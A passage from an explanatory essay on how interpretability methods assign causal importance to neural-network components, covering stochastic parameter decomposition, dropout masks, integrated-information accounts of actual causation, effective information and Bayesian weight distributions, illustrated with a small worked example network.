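For each input x, a subcomponent also has a *causal importance* g_c(x) between 0 and 1, which describes how far one can shrink it without changing the output. If the importance is 0, one can remove the subcomponent completely. If it is 0.95, one can shrink it by up to 5%, and if it is 1, one has to leave it intact. The permitted masks are

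m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) r_c, with every r_c between 0 and 1,

and the output should stay approximately the same for *every* choice of the r's. Since nobody can check infinitely many choices, SPD draws each r_c uniformly at random. Each mask is then uniformly distributed between g_c(x) and 1. A very small trained network for each subcomponent predicts its importance from how strongly V_c responds to the current input.

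Training adjusts the subcomponents and the predicted importances together, so as to reduce the sum of four losses:

- the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents
- the change in the network's output under random masks in all layers
- the change in its output under random masks in one layer at a time
- the total importance, Σ |g_c(x)|^s, where s is a positive exponent

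Without the last of these, training could give every subcomponent an importance of 1 and so never mask anything.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on small networks whose mechanisms they could mostly work out in advance. One network compresses 5 features into 2 hidden dimensions and then reconstructs them, and another does the same with 40 features and 10 dimensions. Each feature uses its own column of the weight matrix, so each should have its own subcomponent. SPD recovered the directions of these columns almost perfectly (an average cosine similarity of 1.000) and their lengths to within about 1%, whereas the earlier method had made them about 10% too short. When Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an extra matrix into the middle of the 5-feature network, SPD found the two additional subcomponents they expected and left the surplus ones close to zero.

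A harder test used a network that approximates 100 functions with only 50 neurons. SPD divided the network's input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one for each function, but treated the output matrix as a single block of 50 subcomponents that work together. Bushnaq and colleagues did not know the right answer for the output matrix beforehand, and the earlier method had divided it into 100. They trust SPD's answer more, partly because its subcomponents reproduce the original computation more closely. This is weaker evidence than the first test provides, because they settled on the correct answer only after seeing the result.

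SPD also handled versions of this network that spread the same kind of computation over two or three layers, though the results varied with the random starting point. In the 50-neuron network, the results depended on how heavily the training penalised total importance. If the penalty was too small, a single input made many subcomponents of the input matrix important. If it was too large, importances fell far below 1, and the output matrix broke up into roughly one piece per feature.

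### How the masks determine what is important

In the example network, treat the outgoing weights of a, b and d as three components, with weights 2, 2 and −1. Unit c's weight is zero, so it has no component. On (1,1), suppose that Y must stay at 1 under every permitted mask. The worst mask leaves d intact and shrinks a and b as far as their importances allow, which gives the condition

2g_a + 2g_b − 1 − 0.5 > 0, or g_a + g_b > 0.75.

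Component d can therefore have an importance of 0. The importances of a and b must add up to just over 0.75, but the condition does not determine how that total is split. If the exponent s is above 1, the penalty is lowest when a and b have about 0.375 each. If s is below 1, it is lowest when one has the whole total and the other has 0. Two identical drivers could then end up with only one counting as a cause.

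SPD normally measures changes in a graded output, not in a yes-or-no answer. If the logit has to stay at 2.5, then a, b and d all need an importance of 1, because shrinking any of them changes it. These importances don't distinguish d, which opposes the output, from a and b, which promote it, so causal importance does not by itself measure probability-raising. It also differs from the ordinary counterfactual test. As Bushnaq and colleagues point out, a subcomponent can be important even if removing it would not change the output, because other parts of the network may compensate.

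SPD's definition of importance requires the output to stay the same for every permitted mask, so it doesn't strictly involve probabilities. The random draws are only a way of checking this requirement. If training eliminated all error, any distribution that covered every permitted mask would work equally well, but in practice some error always remains, so the distribution matters. Suppose that a, b and d all have an importance of 0. Masks drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would change Y in only about 13.5% of runs. If the penalty on total importance outweighed that error, training would give every component an importance of 0, even though switching off a and b together always changes the output.

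### Replacing random masks with worst-case ones

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, encountered this problem when they moved from toy networks to language models. After training with random masks alone, they could find permitted masks that made the reconstruction worse than random. Their new method, VPD, adds adversarial masks to the random ones. They use an optimisation procedure to adjust the adversarial masks, within their permitted ranges, so that the model's output changes as much as possible, and then train to reduce that change.

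VPD divided 24 weight matrices in a four-layer language model with 67 million weights into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, only 205 had an importance above zero at any one position in a text. The original model's prediction error (cross-entropy loss) was 2.71. This rose to 2.72 with all the subcomponents unmasked, and to 2.84 under random masks. The increase under random masks is larger than it may look, because the original model had reached a loss of 2.84 after about 27% of its training.

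Worst-case masks did much more damage. The table gives the KL divergence between the masked and original models' predictions. KL divergence measures how different two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical.

| Steps spent searching for damaging masks | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

So there are combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal completely changes the model's predictions. By the strict definition, the importances are wrong.

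But Bushnaq and colleagues think the strict definition is too demanding. A network may contain more circuits than neurons, with each inactive circuit adding a little interference to the others. This interference normally largely cancels out, but an unrestricted adversary could remove every circuit that pushes the output one way and keep those that push it the other way, which would make all of them look important. When evaluating VPD, they therefore require the adversary to use the same set of r's for every input in a batch, so that it cannot exploit the accidental interference on one input.

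They admit that they don't know how much robustness to demand. They suggest considering which components people will realistically want to remove, and on which inputs, and making sure that harmful combinations are unlikely to be among them. This reintroduces probability as a distribution over the edits that engineers will make to a model, which nobody has yet specified.

### When the network never runs with masks

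A network trained without dropout never runs with random masks, so one could object that masked runs describe damaged networks rather than the network that produced the output. For example, if an experimenter keeps each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads with probability 0.9, the average run loses about 14 heads, and fewer than one run in a million keeps them all.

Manita and colleagues discuss the converse problem, which is that engineers train a dropout network with random masks but then use it without them. The two modes can behave differently, so a network's behavior with masks is not, in general, a reliable guide to its behavior without them. In the example network with p = 0.2, random masks give Y = 1 on (1,1) in only 36% of runs. Multiplying each unit by 0.2 instead gives a logit of 0.1, so the deterministic mode always outputs 1. Manita and colleagues prove that dropout networks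 can approximate a given function well in both modes at once, but they do not prove that training will find such a network.

Dropout may also affect how a model's layers work together. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote. The contributions of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. The pattern was absent from GPT-2 and the Phi models, which Patrawala and colleagues tentatively attribute to dropout in those models' designs. If that is right, independent masks could separate layers that training had adjusted to work as a pair. But McGrath and colleagues' model, trained without dropout, still compensated for a missing layer, so models without dropout are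 not always fragile.

One reply is that removing a single unit also puts the network into a state it would never enter by itself. Any test of what would have happened without a cause does this, and random masks differ only in how much they change. This is a fair answer to someone who accepts single removals, but it doesn't justify dropping half of a model's units at once.

SPD and VPD can be defended better, because they mask only the components they classify as unimportant. If the classification is right, the output should not change, so a change is evidence against the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues also explain why removing all the unimportant components together is not a sufficient test. For every input, someone could invent a component that reproduces the network's output on that input alone, and call it important only there. Removing all the other components would leave the output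 intact, but the decomposition would be only a list of memorised answers. Masks that leave some of the other components partly in place would reveal the problem, because those components would interfere with the output.

This justifies using masks to check a decomposition, but it does not make p = 0.5 a better choice than p = 0.9 for measuring the effect of unit a, since the network contains neither number. A system that keeps dropout on while making predictions is different, because its units do switch on and off at random, with a probability set by its designers.

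## Probabilities from treating every internal state as equally likely

Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *What Caused What?*, ignore the input and give every combination of unit values the same probability, whether or not the network would ever produce it. Random masks, by contrast, start from the state that one input produced and switch parts of it off. With equal probabilities, the 2019 paper develops a probability-raising test for single events that works on deterministic systems, and it names artificial neural networks among the test's targets. One of its examples is AlphaGo, which beat human champions at Go. Engineers can record every value inside AlphaGo and still not know what caused a particular move.

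### How the measure works

The account takes its principles from integrated information theory, which began as a theory of consciousness, but one can do the calculation without accepting that theory.

The analysis uses two consecutive sets of variables, such as one layer of a network and the next, where each later variable depends only on the earlier set. It requires the probability of every later state given every earlier state. Albantakis and colleagues define these probabilities by intervention, so they exist even for earlier states that never occur. In a deterministic network, they are all 0 or 1.

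Intermediate probabilities appear when the analyst fixes only some of the earlier variables. Let x be the values of the fixed variables and y a later event. The analyst averages over every combination of values w that the remaining variables could take:

π(y | x) = (1/N) Σ p(y | do(x, w)),

where the sum runs over all N combinations. Dividing by N gives each combination the same weight, and this is where the uniform distribution enters. Averaging over all the earlier variables, including those in x, gives the unconstrained probability π(y).

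The *effect information* of x about y is

log₂ [π(y | x) / π(y)].

It is positive when x raises the probability of y, and one bit means that the probability doubled. This is Suppes's comparison with an intervention in place of conditioning. The *cause information*, log₂ [π(x | y) / π(x)], measures how much the later event y raises the probability of the earlier event x. Albantakis and colleagues treat an event that lowers the probability of y as having no effect on y.

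A group of variables might pass this test only because one of its members does. To exclude such groups, the analyst divides each group into parts in every permitted way and finds the division that loses the least information. The loss at that division is the group's *integrated* information. If it is zero, the group is reducible and has no effect beyond those of its parts. For a single variable, the only division cuts it off completely, so its integrated information equals its effect information.

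An event has at most one actual cause, which may be a group. The actual cause is the candidate with the most integrated cause information, or a smaller part of that candidate if the part scores equally well. If two candidates tie and neither contains the other, the cause is undetermined. The analyst selects actual effects in the same way, starting from the earlier event, and the two selections can produce different cause-effect pairs.

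### Logic gates and a three-pixel classifier

In each of these examples, both inputs A and B are 1 and so is the output. The values follow from the formulas above.

| Output is 1 when | Unconstrained probability | Gain from A = 1 | Actual cause | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B is 1 | 3/4 | 0.415 bits | A or B, undetermined | 0.415 bits |
| A and B are both 1 | 1/4 | 1 bit | A and B together | 2 bits |
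| A and B are equal | 1/2 | 0 | A and B together | 1 bit |
| anything except A = 1, B = 0 | 3/4 | negative | B | 0.415 bits |

In the story for the last row, an assassin poisons the king's tea (A), a bodyguard gives him an antidote (B), and the king survives. The bodyguard caused the survival and the assassin didn't, as most people would say. The second row is less conventional, because on most accounts A and B would be two separate causes.

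A more elaborate example shows why Albantakis and colleagues distinguish causes from effects. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. A loads the gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. Averaged over all eight combinations of their actions, the probability of death is 5/8. A's loading raises it to 3/4, a gain of 0.263 bits, so the loading "has an effect" on the death even though nobody fired that gun. C's shot raises it to 1, a gain of 0.678 bits, and is the one actual cause. If the analyst holds B's not shooting fixed as a background condition, A's effect disappears.

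The classifier takes three pixels, A, B and C, as input. A dot detector turns on when exactly one pixel is lit, a segment detector when the lit pixels are A and B, or B and C, and a line detector when all three are lit. On the image 001, only the dot detector turns on.

The lit pixel, C, lowers the probability of a dot from 3/8 to 1/4, because three of the four images with C lit aren't dots. A dark A raises the probability to 1/2, as does a dark B. The actual cause of the dot detector's being on is the whole image, with a strength of log₂(8/3), or about 1.415 bits. This agrees with the ordinary counterfactual test, since changing any one pixel would turn the detector off. The actual cause of the segment detector's staying off is that B is dark (0.415 bits). The cause of the line detector's staying off is undetermined between A and B (0.193 bits).

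Albantakis and colleagues also prove a result about threshold units, which are among the simplest models of a neuron. If such a unit turns on when at least *k* of its equally weighted inputs are on, the actual cause of its turning on is a group of exactly *k* inputs that were on. When more than *k* were on, the account doesn't determine which of these groups is the cause, as with the OR gate.

### The example network

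If every internal state is equally likely, each of a, b, c and d is independently 0 or 1 with probability one half. Random masks with p = 0.5 produced the same distribution on the input (1,1), so P(Y = 1) is again 3/4. Here, however, the distribution is the same for every input.

| Unit | P(Y = 1) when the unit is 1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.415 bits |
| b | 1 | 0.415 bits |
| c | 3/4 | 0 |
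| d | 3/4 | 0 |

The idle copy and the weak inhibitor gain nothing. On the input (1,1), a and b both have an effect on the output, and it is undetermined which of them is the actual cause, as in the first row of the gate table. On (1,0), b = 0 lowers the probability of Y = 1 to 1/2, so a is the only actual cause. On (0,0), the output is 0, which has an unconstrained probability of 1/4. Its actual cause is that a and b are both 0, with a strength of 2 bits. Zero ablation and random masks both missed this cause.

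These answers are sensible on all four inputs, and the analyst didn't have to choose a noise level, a dropout rate or a dataset. But the strengths are less informative than the verdicts. Unit a has a strength of 0.415 bits on both (1,0) and (1,1), although removing it changes the output only on (1,0), because averaging over b ignores the value b actually had.

### Effective information

The same uniform distribution can also measure a whole layer. Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, force every unit in a layer to take an independent random value and calculate how much the next layer's state then reveals about those values. They call this the *effective information* of the connection between the layers:

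EI = I(L₁; L₂) under do(L₁ = uniform).

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable provides about another. In a deterministic layer, the perturbed values leave no uncertainty about the result, so EI is the entropy of the next layer when the perturbed values are uniformly distributed. In the example network, the output is 1 three times in four, so EI is 0.811 bits.

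Marrow and colleagues divided each unit's range into equal bins and injected ten million random samples. They trained one kind of network to identify species of iris from four measurements, and another to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. To keep the calculation manageable, they shrank the digit images to 5 by 5 pixels and used only the digits 0 to 4. The hidden layers had five or six units each, and they did three training runs per task.

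EI changed most while the networks' errors were falling fastest, and stayed roughly flat once a network had begun to overfit (to improve on its training data without improving on new data). For a single connection into a sigmoid unit, whose output lies between 0 and 1, EI rose with the weight until the weight reached about 2.72 and then fell. The largest weights are therefore not the strongest causes by this measure, because a very large weight pushes the output close to 1 for almost any input, and varying the input then makes little difference.

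They also divide EI into two parts. *Sensitivity* is the total information that the connections would carry if each operated alone, and *degeneracy* is the amount of it lost because the connections overlap. In the example network, a and b would each carry 1 bit alone and c and d would carry none, so sensitivity is 2 bits and degeneracy is 1.189 bits. During training, the layers of the digit networks moved further apart on these two quantities than those of the iris networks. When Marrow and colleagues added redundant layers to a digit network, the layers hardly moved. They suggest that this separation between layers may help networks generalise, but two tasks with three runs each are weak evidence.

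### The argument for equal weights

Mutual information calculated from a dataset changes when the dataset does. Marrow and colleagues argue that this makes it unsuitable for explaining generalisation, which concerns how a network handles data that nobody has collected yet. They want a quantity that depends only on the network's weights and connections. Randomising a layer also guarantees that any information in the next layer came from the intervention.

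EI is 0.811 bits for all five datasets used earlier to test unit a, but the mutual information between the hidden units and Y varies. The mutual information is 0.811 bits when the two inputs are fair and independent, 1 bit when x2 is always 0 or always equals x1, and zero when x2 is always 1 or always the opposite of x1.

Albantakis and colleagues make a similar argument about single events. If one input to an OR gate is on much more often than the other, they say, the two are still equal causes of the output when both are on, because how often an event happens has no bearing on what it caused on a particular occasion. Averaging over a dataset breaks this rule, since it gave a and b unequal effects when one was on more often. Albantakis and colleagues accept using observed frequencies to measure *expected* causal strength, as Janzing and colleagues do, but not to decide what caused a particular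 event.

This is a good reason not to use the dataset's frequencies in a claim about one run, but it doesn't justify replacing them with equal frequencies. The example network's mechanism assigns an output to each of sixteen hidden states but doesn't assign probabilities to the states, so giving each one 1/16 is an additional assumption. Equal probabilities treat a and b alike, but so would any other distribution that is symmetric between them.

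### States that never occur

Only four of the sixteen hidden states can occur on real inputs, so three-quarters of the probability goes to states that the network cannot reach. Gaussian noise may also produce unfamiliar states, but when every state is equally likely, such states usually get nearly all of the probability. For example, if 20 on/off inputs determine a layer of 100 on/off units, at most one state in about 10²⁴ can occur.

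In the example network this does no harm, since the output depends only on a and b, and all four of their combinations occur. But it can matter if c has the same outgoing weight as a. The output is still the same on all four inputs, and with fair inputs, setting b to 1 rather than 0 still raises the probability of Y = 1 by 0.5. However, b's gain under the uniform distribution falls from 0.415 to 0.193 bits, because Y is now 0 only when a, b and c are all 0. If ten units copied x1 in this way, b's gain would be about 0.0007 bits. A researcher who ignored tiny values would conclude that b has no effect, although b determines the output whenever x1 is 0.

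As a defender could reply, the copies do change the mechanism, because someone would now have to disable all of them to make the output depend on b. But any input turns the copies either all on or all off, whereas under the uniform distribution some are almost always on while others are off.

Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis requires the transition probabilities for every state, including rarely observed ones, and that an exhaustive calculation is feasible only for small systems. The analysis also covers only one step at a time, so it doesn't yet deal with causes that act through several layers.

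### Dividing up a continuous range

Most units in trained networks take continuous values, so "equally likely" has no single meaning for them. Suppose a could take any value while b and d stay at 0. The output is 1 when a is above 0.25. The table shows the gain from a = 1 under four versions of the uniform distribution.

| Uniform over | P(Y = 1) | Gain from a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.415 bits |
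| a from 0 to 10 | 0.975 | 0.037 bits |
| a from −1 to 1 | 0.375 | 1.415 bits |
| a² from 0 to 1, with a positive | 0.9375 | 0.093 bits |

A sigmoid unit has a natural range, but many other units have no upper limit, so the analyst has to choose one. In the last row, the range is still 0 to 1 but is measured on a different scale, and the gain falls by more than three-quarters.

Marrow and colleagues say that the number of bins determines the height of their curves, though the curves rose and fell in the same way with 8, 16, 32 or 64 bins. A unit that exactly copies its input carries 3 bits with 8 equal bins and 6 bits with 64, and the figure keeps growing as the bins shrink. In the preprint of the same study, they report that for a layer of 30 units feeding another 30, the total information between pairs of units converged to about the same value once there were enough bins. This is probably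 because the other 29 inputs act like noise, which limits how much finer bins can reveal. With 256 bins, convergence sometimes took millions of samples.

Using a fixed number of bins is good enough for following one network through training, which is mostly what Marrow and colleagues do, but it doesn't justify a cutoff in bits for deciding which units count as causes.

*Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* (2022) calculates EI for continuous networks without bins. It assumes that the inputs lie between −L and L, where L is a large number, and treats the network's output as the centre of a bell-shaped distribution whose width comes from the network's prediction error. The resulting EI depends on these assumptions about range and noise. For a unit that copies its input, doubling L or halving the width of the noise adds about one bit to the EI.

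### Equal weights at which scale?

The probabilities also depend on how finely we describe the states. In the example network, we can merge the hidden states into two: one where a or b is on, and one where both are off. Weighting these two states equally makes P(Y = 1) equal to 1/2. Having at least one driver on now gains 1 bit, and EI rises from 0.811 bits to 1, although the network has not changed.

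In the theory of causal emergence, increases of this kind count as discoveries. According to the theory, a coarse description of a system can have stronger causal relationships than a detailed one, and the original method was to look for the description with the highest EI. Hoel (2025) acknowledges in *Causal Emergence 2.0* that critics objected to the original version's reliance on a uniform distribution, and has revised the theory partly in response.

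He still recommends equal weights, applied separately at each scale. Otherwise, he argues, anyone measuring how strongly a light switch controls a bulb would have to account for every atom in both. That is a fair point about light switches, but equal weights over the detailed states give a different distribution from equal weights over the coarse ones, and it is hard to see how both could come from the mechanism alone.

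The revised theory uses two quantities, each averaged over a system's states. *Sufficiency* is P(e | c), the probability of the effect given the cause, and *necessity* is 1 − P(e | not-c). Hoel says that gains at a coarser scale no longer depend on the uniform distribution, and gives an eight-state system in which a gain appears even with the observed distribution at both scales. This example shows that a gain can remain when the distribution changes, though its size may differ.

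In the example network, the sufficiency of a = 1 for Y = 1 is 1 under any distribution. Its necessity is the probability that b is off when a is off, which depends on the distribution.

Hoel proposes applying the revised theory to deep networks, but tests it only on small artificial systems. A more recent study of trained networks uses a different measure. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) asks whether a learned summary V of a network's state predicts its own next value better than the individual neurons do:

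Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(neuron i now; V next).

A positive Ψ is enough to establish causal emergence. With many neurons Ψ can be negative, so the study mainly tracks how it changes during training.

The value of Ψ depends on how often the network visits each state, rather than on a built-in uniform distribution. Hoel objects to measures of this type because he thinks causation should not depend on the data. He notes that in a ring of gates that each copy the previous one, mutual information depends entirely on how varied the starting states are, even though every gate always determines the next.

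## Probabilities from uncertain weights: Bayesian networks, ensembles and training seeds

Every source of probability so far has kept the trained weights, apart from masks that shrink parts of them. A researcher can also fix the input and let the weights vary. If p(W) is a distribution over complete sets of weights W, the probability of output Y after setting unit h to v is

P(Y | do(h = v), x) = ∫ P(Y | do(h = v), x, W) p(W) dW.

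For any single W, the probability inside the integral is 0 or 1, so the integral equals the share of networks, weighted by p(W), that output Y when the unit is set to v. What that share means depends on where p(W) comes from.

### Three distributions over weights

A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior, p(W), which describes how plausible each set of weights is before training. It then updates the prior on the training data D:

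p(W | D) = p(D | W) p(W) / p(D).

Statisticians call the resulting distribution the posterior. Under it, "the probability of the output given the feature" is how confident someone should be in the output if they know the training data and accept the prior, but haven't seen the trained weights. Nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly, but there are ways to approximate it, including Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the trained weights.

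A simpler method adds random noise to the trained weights to make slightly altered copies of the network. The probability is then the share of copies that give the output when the feature has a certain value. This probability does not indicate which weights the data support.

Researchers can also retrain the network with different random seeds, which determine its initial weights. The probability is then how often training produces a network that gives the output when the feature has that value. To estimate this probability, researchers have to find the same feature in every trained network.

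### The example network with uncertain weights

Take the input (1,1) again, where no single removal changes Y. Draw the outgoing weights of a and b independently from a normal distribution with mean 2, and that of c from one with mean 0, each with standard deviation 0.5. Keep d's weight and the bias fixed. The logit has a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, so

P(Y = 1) = Φ(2.5 / √0.75) ≈ 0.998,

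where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

| Unit set to 0 | Mean logit | Variance | P(Y = 1) | Effect of the unit's presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.9981 | – |
| a or b | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.7602 | +0.238 |
| c | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.9998 | −0.002 |
| d | 3.5 | 0.75 | 1.0000 | −0.002 |

The two drivers now raise the probability of the output, and the inhibitor lowers it slightly. But the unread copy c has also become causally relevant, with an effect about as large as d's. On average c adds nothing to the logit, but it makes the logit more variable. Because the logit is usually well above zero, the extra variation moves it from positive to negative more often than from negative to positive. If we hold a and b at 0, the mean logit is −1.5 and c has the opposite effect, raising the probability of Y = 1 from 0 to about 0.001.

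A cutoff of 0.01 would exclude c here, but also d. On the input (1,0), c lowers the probability by 0.016, so the cutoff would not exclude it.

The effects also depend on how uncertain the weights are. The next table gives all three weights the same standard deviation.

| Standard deviation | Effect of a | Effect of c | Effect of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.079 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | +0.238 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
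| 1 | +0.287 | −0.036 | −0.053 |

The effects also depend on the kind of noise. If we multiply each weight by a random number close to 1, instead of adding a random number to it, c's weight stays at exactly zero and c has no effect. A standard deviation of 25% gives the weights of a and b the same spread as before, but the effect of a falls to 0.16.

The draws above also assume that the weights are independent. Since c equals a on every input, the training data can constrain only the sum of their outgoing weights. If the prior is symmetric in those two weights, the posterior is too, and a and c are then equally strong causes. They differ in the draws above only because the draws are centred on the trained weights, 2 and 0.

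Conditioning on a is still impossible, because the input fixes its value. If the incoming weights varied as well, a could take other values, but its value would also be evidence about which network we had drawn. Conditioning on a would then mix its effect with the effects of any weights that tend to vary with it.

### Explaining Bayesian networks, and NoiseGrad

In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) used weight distributions to study which parts of an image a classifier relies on. An ordinary explanation method produces one heatmap per image. They drew many sets of weights and made a heatmap for each set, which gave them a distribution over explanations. They summarised this distribution by its average and by the 5th and 95th percentiles of each pixel's score. The 5th percentile is high only where nearly all the networks use the pixel, while the 95th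 is high wherever at least a few do.

To test this, they placed handwritten digits on random photographs, so that only the digit's pixels should matter. They drew weights in three ways: training 100 small networks from different starting points, Laplace approximation and dropout. They made 100 heatmaps for each of 10,000 images. The table shows the share of positive relevance that fell on the digit.

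| Heatmap | Retrained networks | Laplace | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network with the mean weights | – | 0.846 | 0.918 |
| Average | 0.936 | 0.851 | 0.914 |
| 5th percentile | 1.000 | 0.783 | 0.988 |
| 95th percentile | 0.774 | 0.700 | 0.870 |

Averaging over the weights made almost no difference in the cases that could be compared with a single network. The 5th percentile did best for retrained networks and dropout, but it did worse than a single network under the Laplace approximation. Bykov and colleagues nevertheless describe the 5th percentile's results on this measure as overwhelmingly the best.

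They also prove that, for several common methods, the average heatmap is the heatmap of the networks' average prediction. It therefore explains the networks' combined output and may not describe any single network. They sorted the heatmaps for one picture of trousers into seven clusters, which they interpret as different strategies for classifying the same image.

On pictures of horses with a photographer's watermark, the watermark was prominent even in the 5th-percentile heatmap, so about 95% of the drawn networks relied on it. That percentage is a probability that a feature is a cause, whereas the tests in the philosophical literature are for whether the feature raises the probability of the effect.

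In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) multiplied every trained weight by Gaussian noise with a mean of 1 and averaged the heatmaps of the noisy copies, without trying to approximate the posterior closely. They recommend enough noise to remove about 5% of the network's accuracy above chance. On 256 of the digit images, the localisation score rose from 0.73 without noise to 0.83, about the same as with noise added to the image instead. The heatmaps also changed less when the image changed slightly (0.022, against 0.076 without noise and 0.059 with image noise).

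They explain the improvement by suggesting that some noisy copies have a decision boundary close to the image, which strengthens the signal. The same happens with unit a on (1,1). The trained network is not close to changing its answer when a is removed, but some of the altered copies are, and all of a's effect comes from those copies. This may help find features that could matter, but a better heatmap is not evidence that those features mattered in the original run.

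### Staying close to the trained network

Both studies explained input pixels. For internal components, researchers have more recently sampled a posterior that they keep close to one trained network. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, use

p(w) ∝ exp{−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²}.

Here w* is the trained weights and L is the loss (the model's prediction error on the data). nβ determines how strongly the distribution favours low loss, and γ determines how strongly it favours closeness to w*. They say that sampling the whole posterior would be infeasible, and they also want to study a specific trained model. *From Global to Local* (2025) notes that Bayesian methods for estimating a model's uncertainty often work similarly, training one network and then sampling around it.

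Baker and colleagues sample changes to one attention head's weights at a time. They take the head to promote a token if the changes that make that token less probable tend to raise the overall loss, and to suppress it if the changes that make it more probable tend to raise the loss. *Patterning* (2026) uses the same kind of sampling to measure a head's "slack", or how far its weights can move without raising the loss much.

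They tested this on a two-layer transformer with 3 million weights and 16 heads. A statistical summary of the scores separated the five heads of the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, from the other eleven, but the pattern that separated them explained only 1.83% of the variance in the first layer and 0.39% in the second. The scores for individual tokens barely correlated with the effect of ablation. Baker and colleagues take this weak correlation as a sign that the method provides new information, but it could also mean that the scores don't measure what a head contributes to the output.

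Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that the standard sampler moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. They therefore accepted only draws that nearly preserved the predictions and moved no group of weights by more than half its typical size.

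For a bracket-matching task, they estimated how tightly the task constrains the weights of each of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs. The ranking agreed fairly well with the ranking from zero ablation (a rank correlation of 0.64). For brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. They also followed a related measure, the average steepness of the loss around the trained weights, through 154 stages of training. Changes in this measure correlated with changes in the ablation effects, with a median correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced each component's ablation effect with the median across the model, so most of the agreement reflects a trend that the whole model shares.

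Ji and colleagues also point out that changing a component's weights has exactly the same effect on the prediction as patching the resulting change into its output. In the example network on input (1,1), lowering a's outgoing weight from 2 to 1.5 reduces the logit by 0.5, and so does patching a's contribution directly. On a single input, then, random weights are a kind of random activation patching. They also make the changes consistent across inputs, since one draw of the weights determines the change on every input.

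### When unit 5 is no longer unit 5

Small changes to the weights leave a unit with much the same connections and role, but a new seed doesn't, because nothing in training makes the fifth unit of a layer do the same job in every run. Swapping two units in an ordinary layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. If the prior is also unchanged by such swaps, so is the full posterior, and units 5 and 6 then have exactly the same average effect.

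Suppose retraining the example network always produced the same four units, but in a random order. With fair inputs, each position would have an average effect of 0.25 over the training runs, the mean of the four units' effects (0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0). A test that identified units by position could not distinguish the drivers from the rest.

The alternative is to look for a matching unit in each run, but often there isn't one. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seed. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. They subtracted the best correlation they could get from random mixtures of that other model's neurons, then averaged the differences over the four models. They called a neuron universal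 if its average was above 0.5.

Only 4.16% of neurons in GPT2-small met this standard, as did about 1.3% in GPT2-medium (1,253 of 98,304) and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no threshold is principled. The lower share in GPT2-medium does not necessarily mean that its neurons recur less, because, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out, the subtracted baseline may grow with model size.

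*Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, by Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), reports a newer figure for GPT-2 Small, counting 5.71% of its neurons as universal. This drops to 2.41% with a threshold of 0.6 and rises to 11.33% with one of 0.4. They matched neurons with one other model at a time, used 5 million tokens and stopped three-quarters of the way through training, so the difference from Gurnee and colleagues' figure doesn't show that recurrence is more common than it seemed. Neuron identity was much more stable within a training run, where over 80% of the universal neurons at one stage were still universal at a later one.

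Nandan and colleagues report that zeroing all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. If this is right, the neurons without counterparts may not matter much. But they make up about 94% of the total, so the result is surprising enough to need replication.

When a unit has no match in some training runs, the researcher has to decide how to count those runs. Suppose a unit exists in one run out of five and has an effect of 0.5 in that run. Its average effect is 0.1 if the other four runs count as zero and 0.5 if they are excluded.

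Even a perfect match in activations may pair the wrong units. Units a and c always have the same value, so matching units by correlation could pair the driver in one run with the idle copy in another.

Features may recur across seeds even though individual neurons don't. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that networks trained from different seeds learn the same features up to a rotation, so rotating one network's internal space to fit the other's makes the feature directions match. If so, the candidate cause would have an identity that doesn't depend on its position, though a sufficiently flexible search for rotations could also find matches by chance.

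Researchers can also identify components by what they do. Baker and colleagues found the same separation of the induction circuit in all four training runs, and *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports similar large-scale structure across seeds, with some unexplained differences. Identifying components by what they do seems the most promising approach for general claims such as "induction heads make this model continue repeated text". But it is circular if researchers select components by their effect on an output and then test whether they have that effect.

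### The trained network, or our ignorance of it?

On (1,1), the effect of a is 0.24 because removing a changes Y from 1 to 0 in about 24% of the drawn networks. The opposite change almost never happens, since it would require a to have a negative weight, four standard deviations below its mean. So 0.24 is almost exactly the probability that the output depends on a in a network drawn from this distribution. But you can tell from the trained weights that the output doesn't depend on a in this network.

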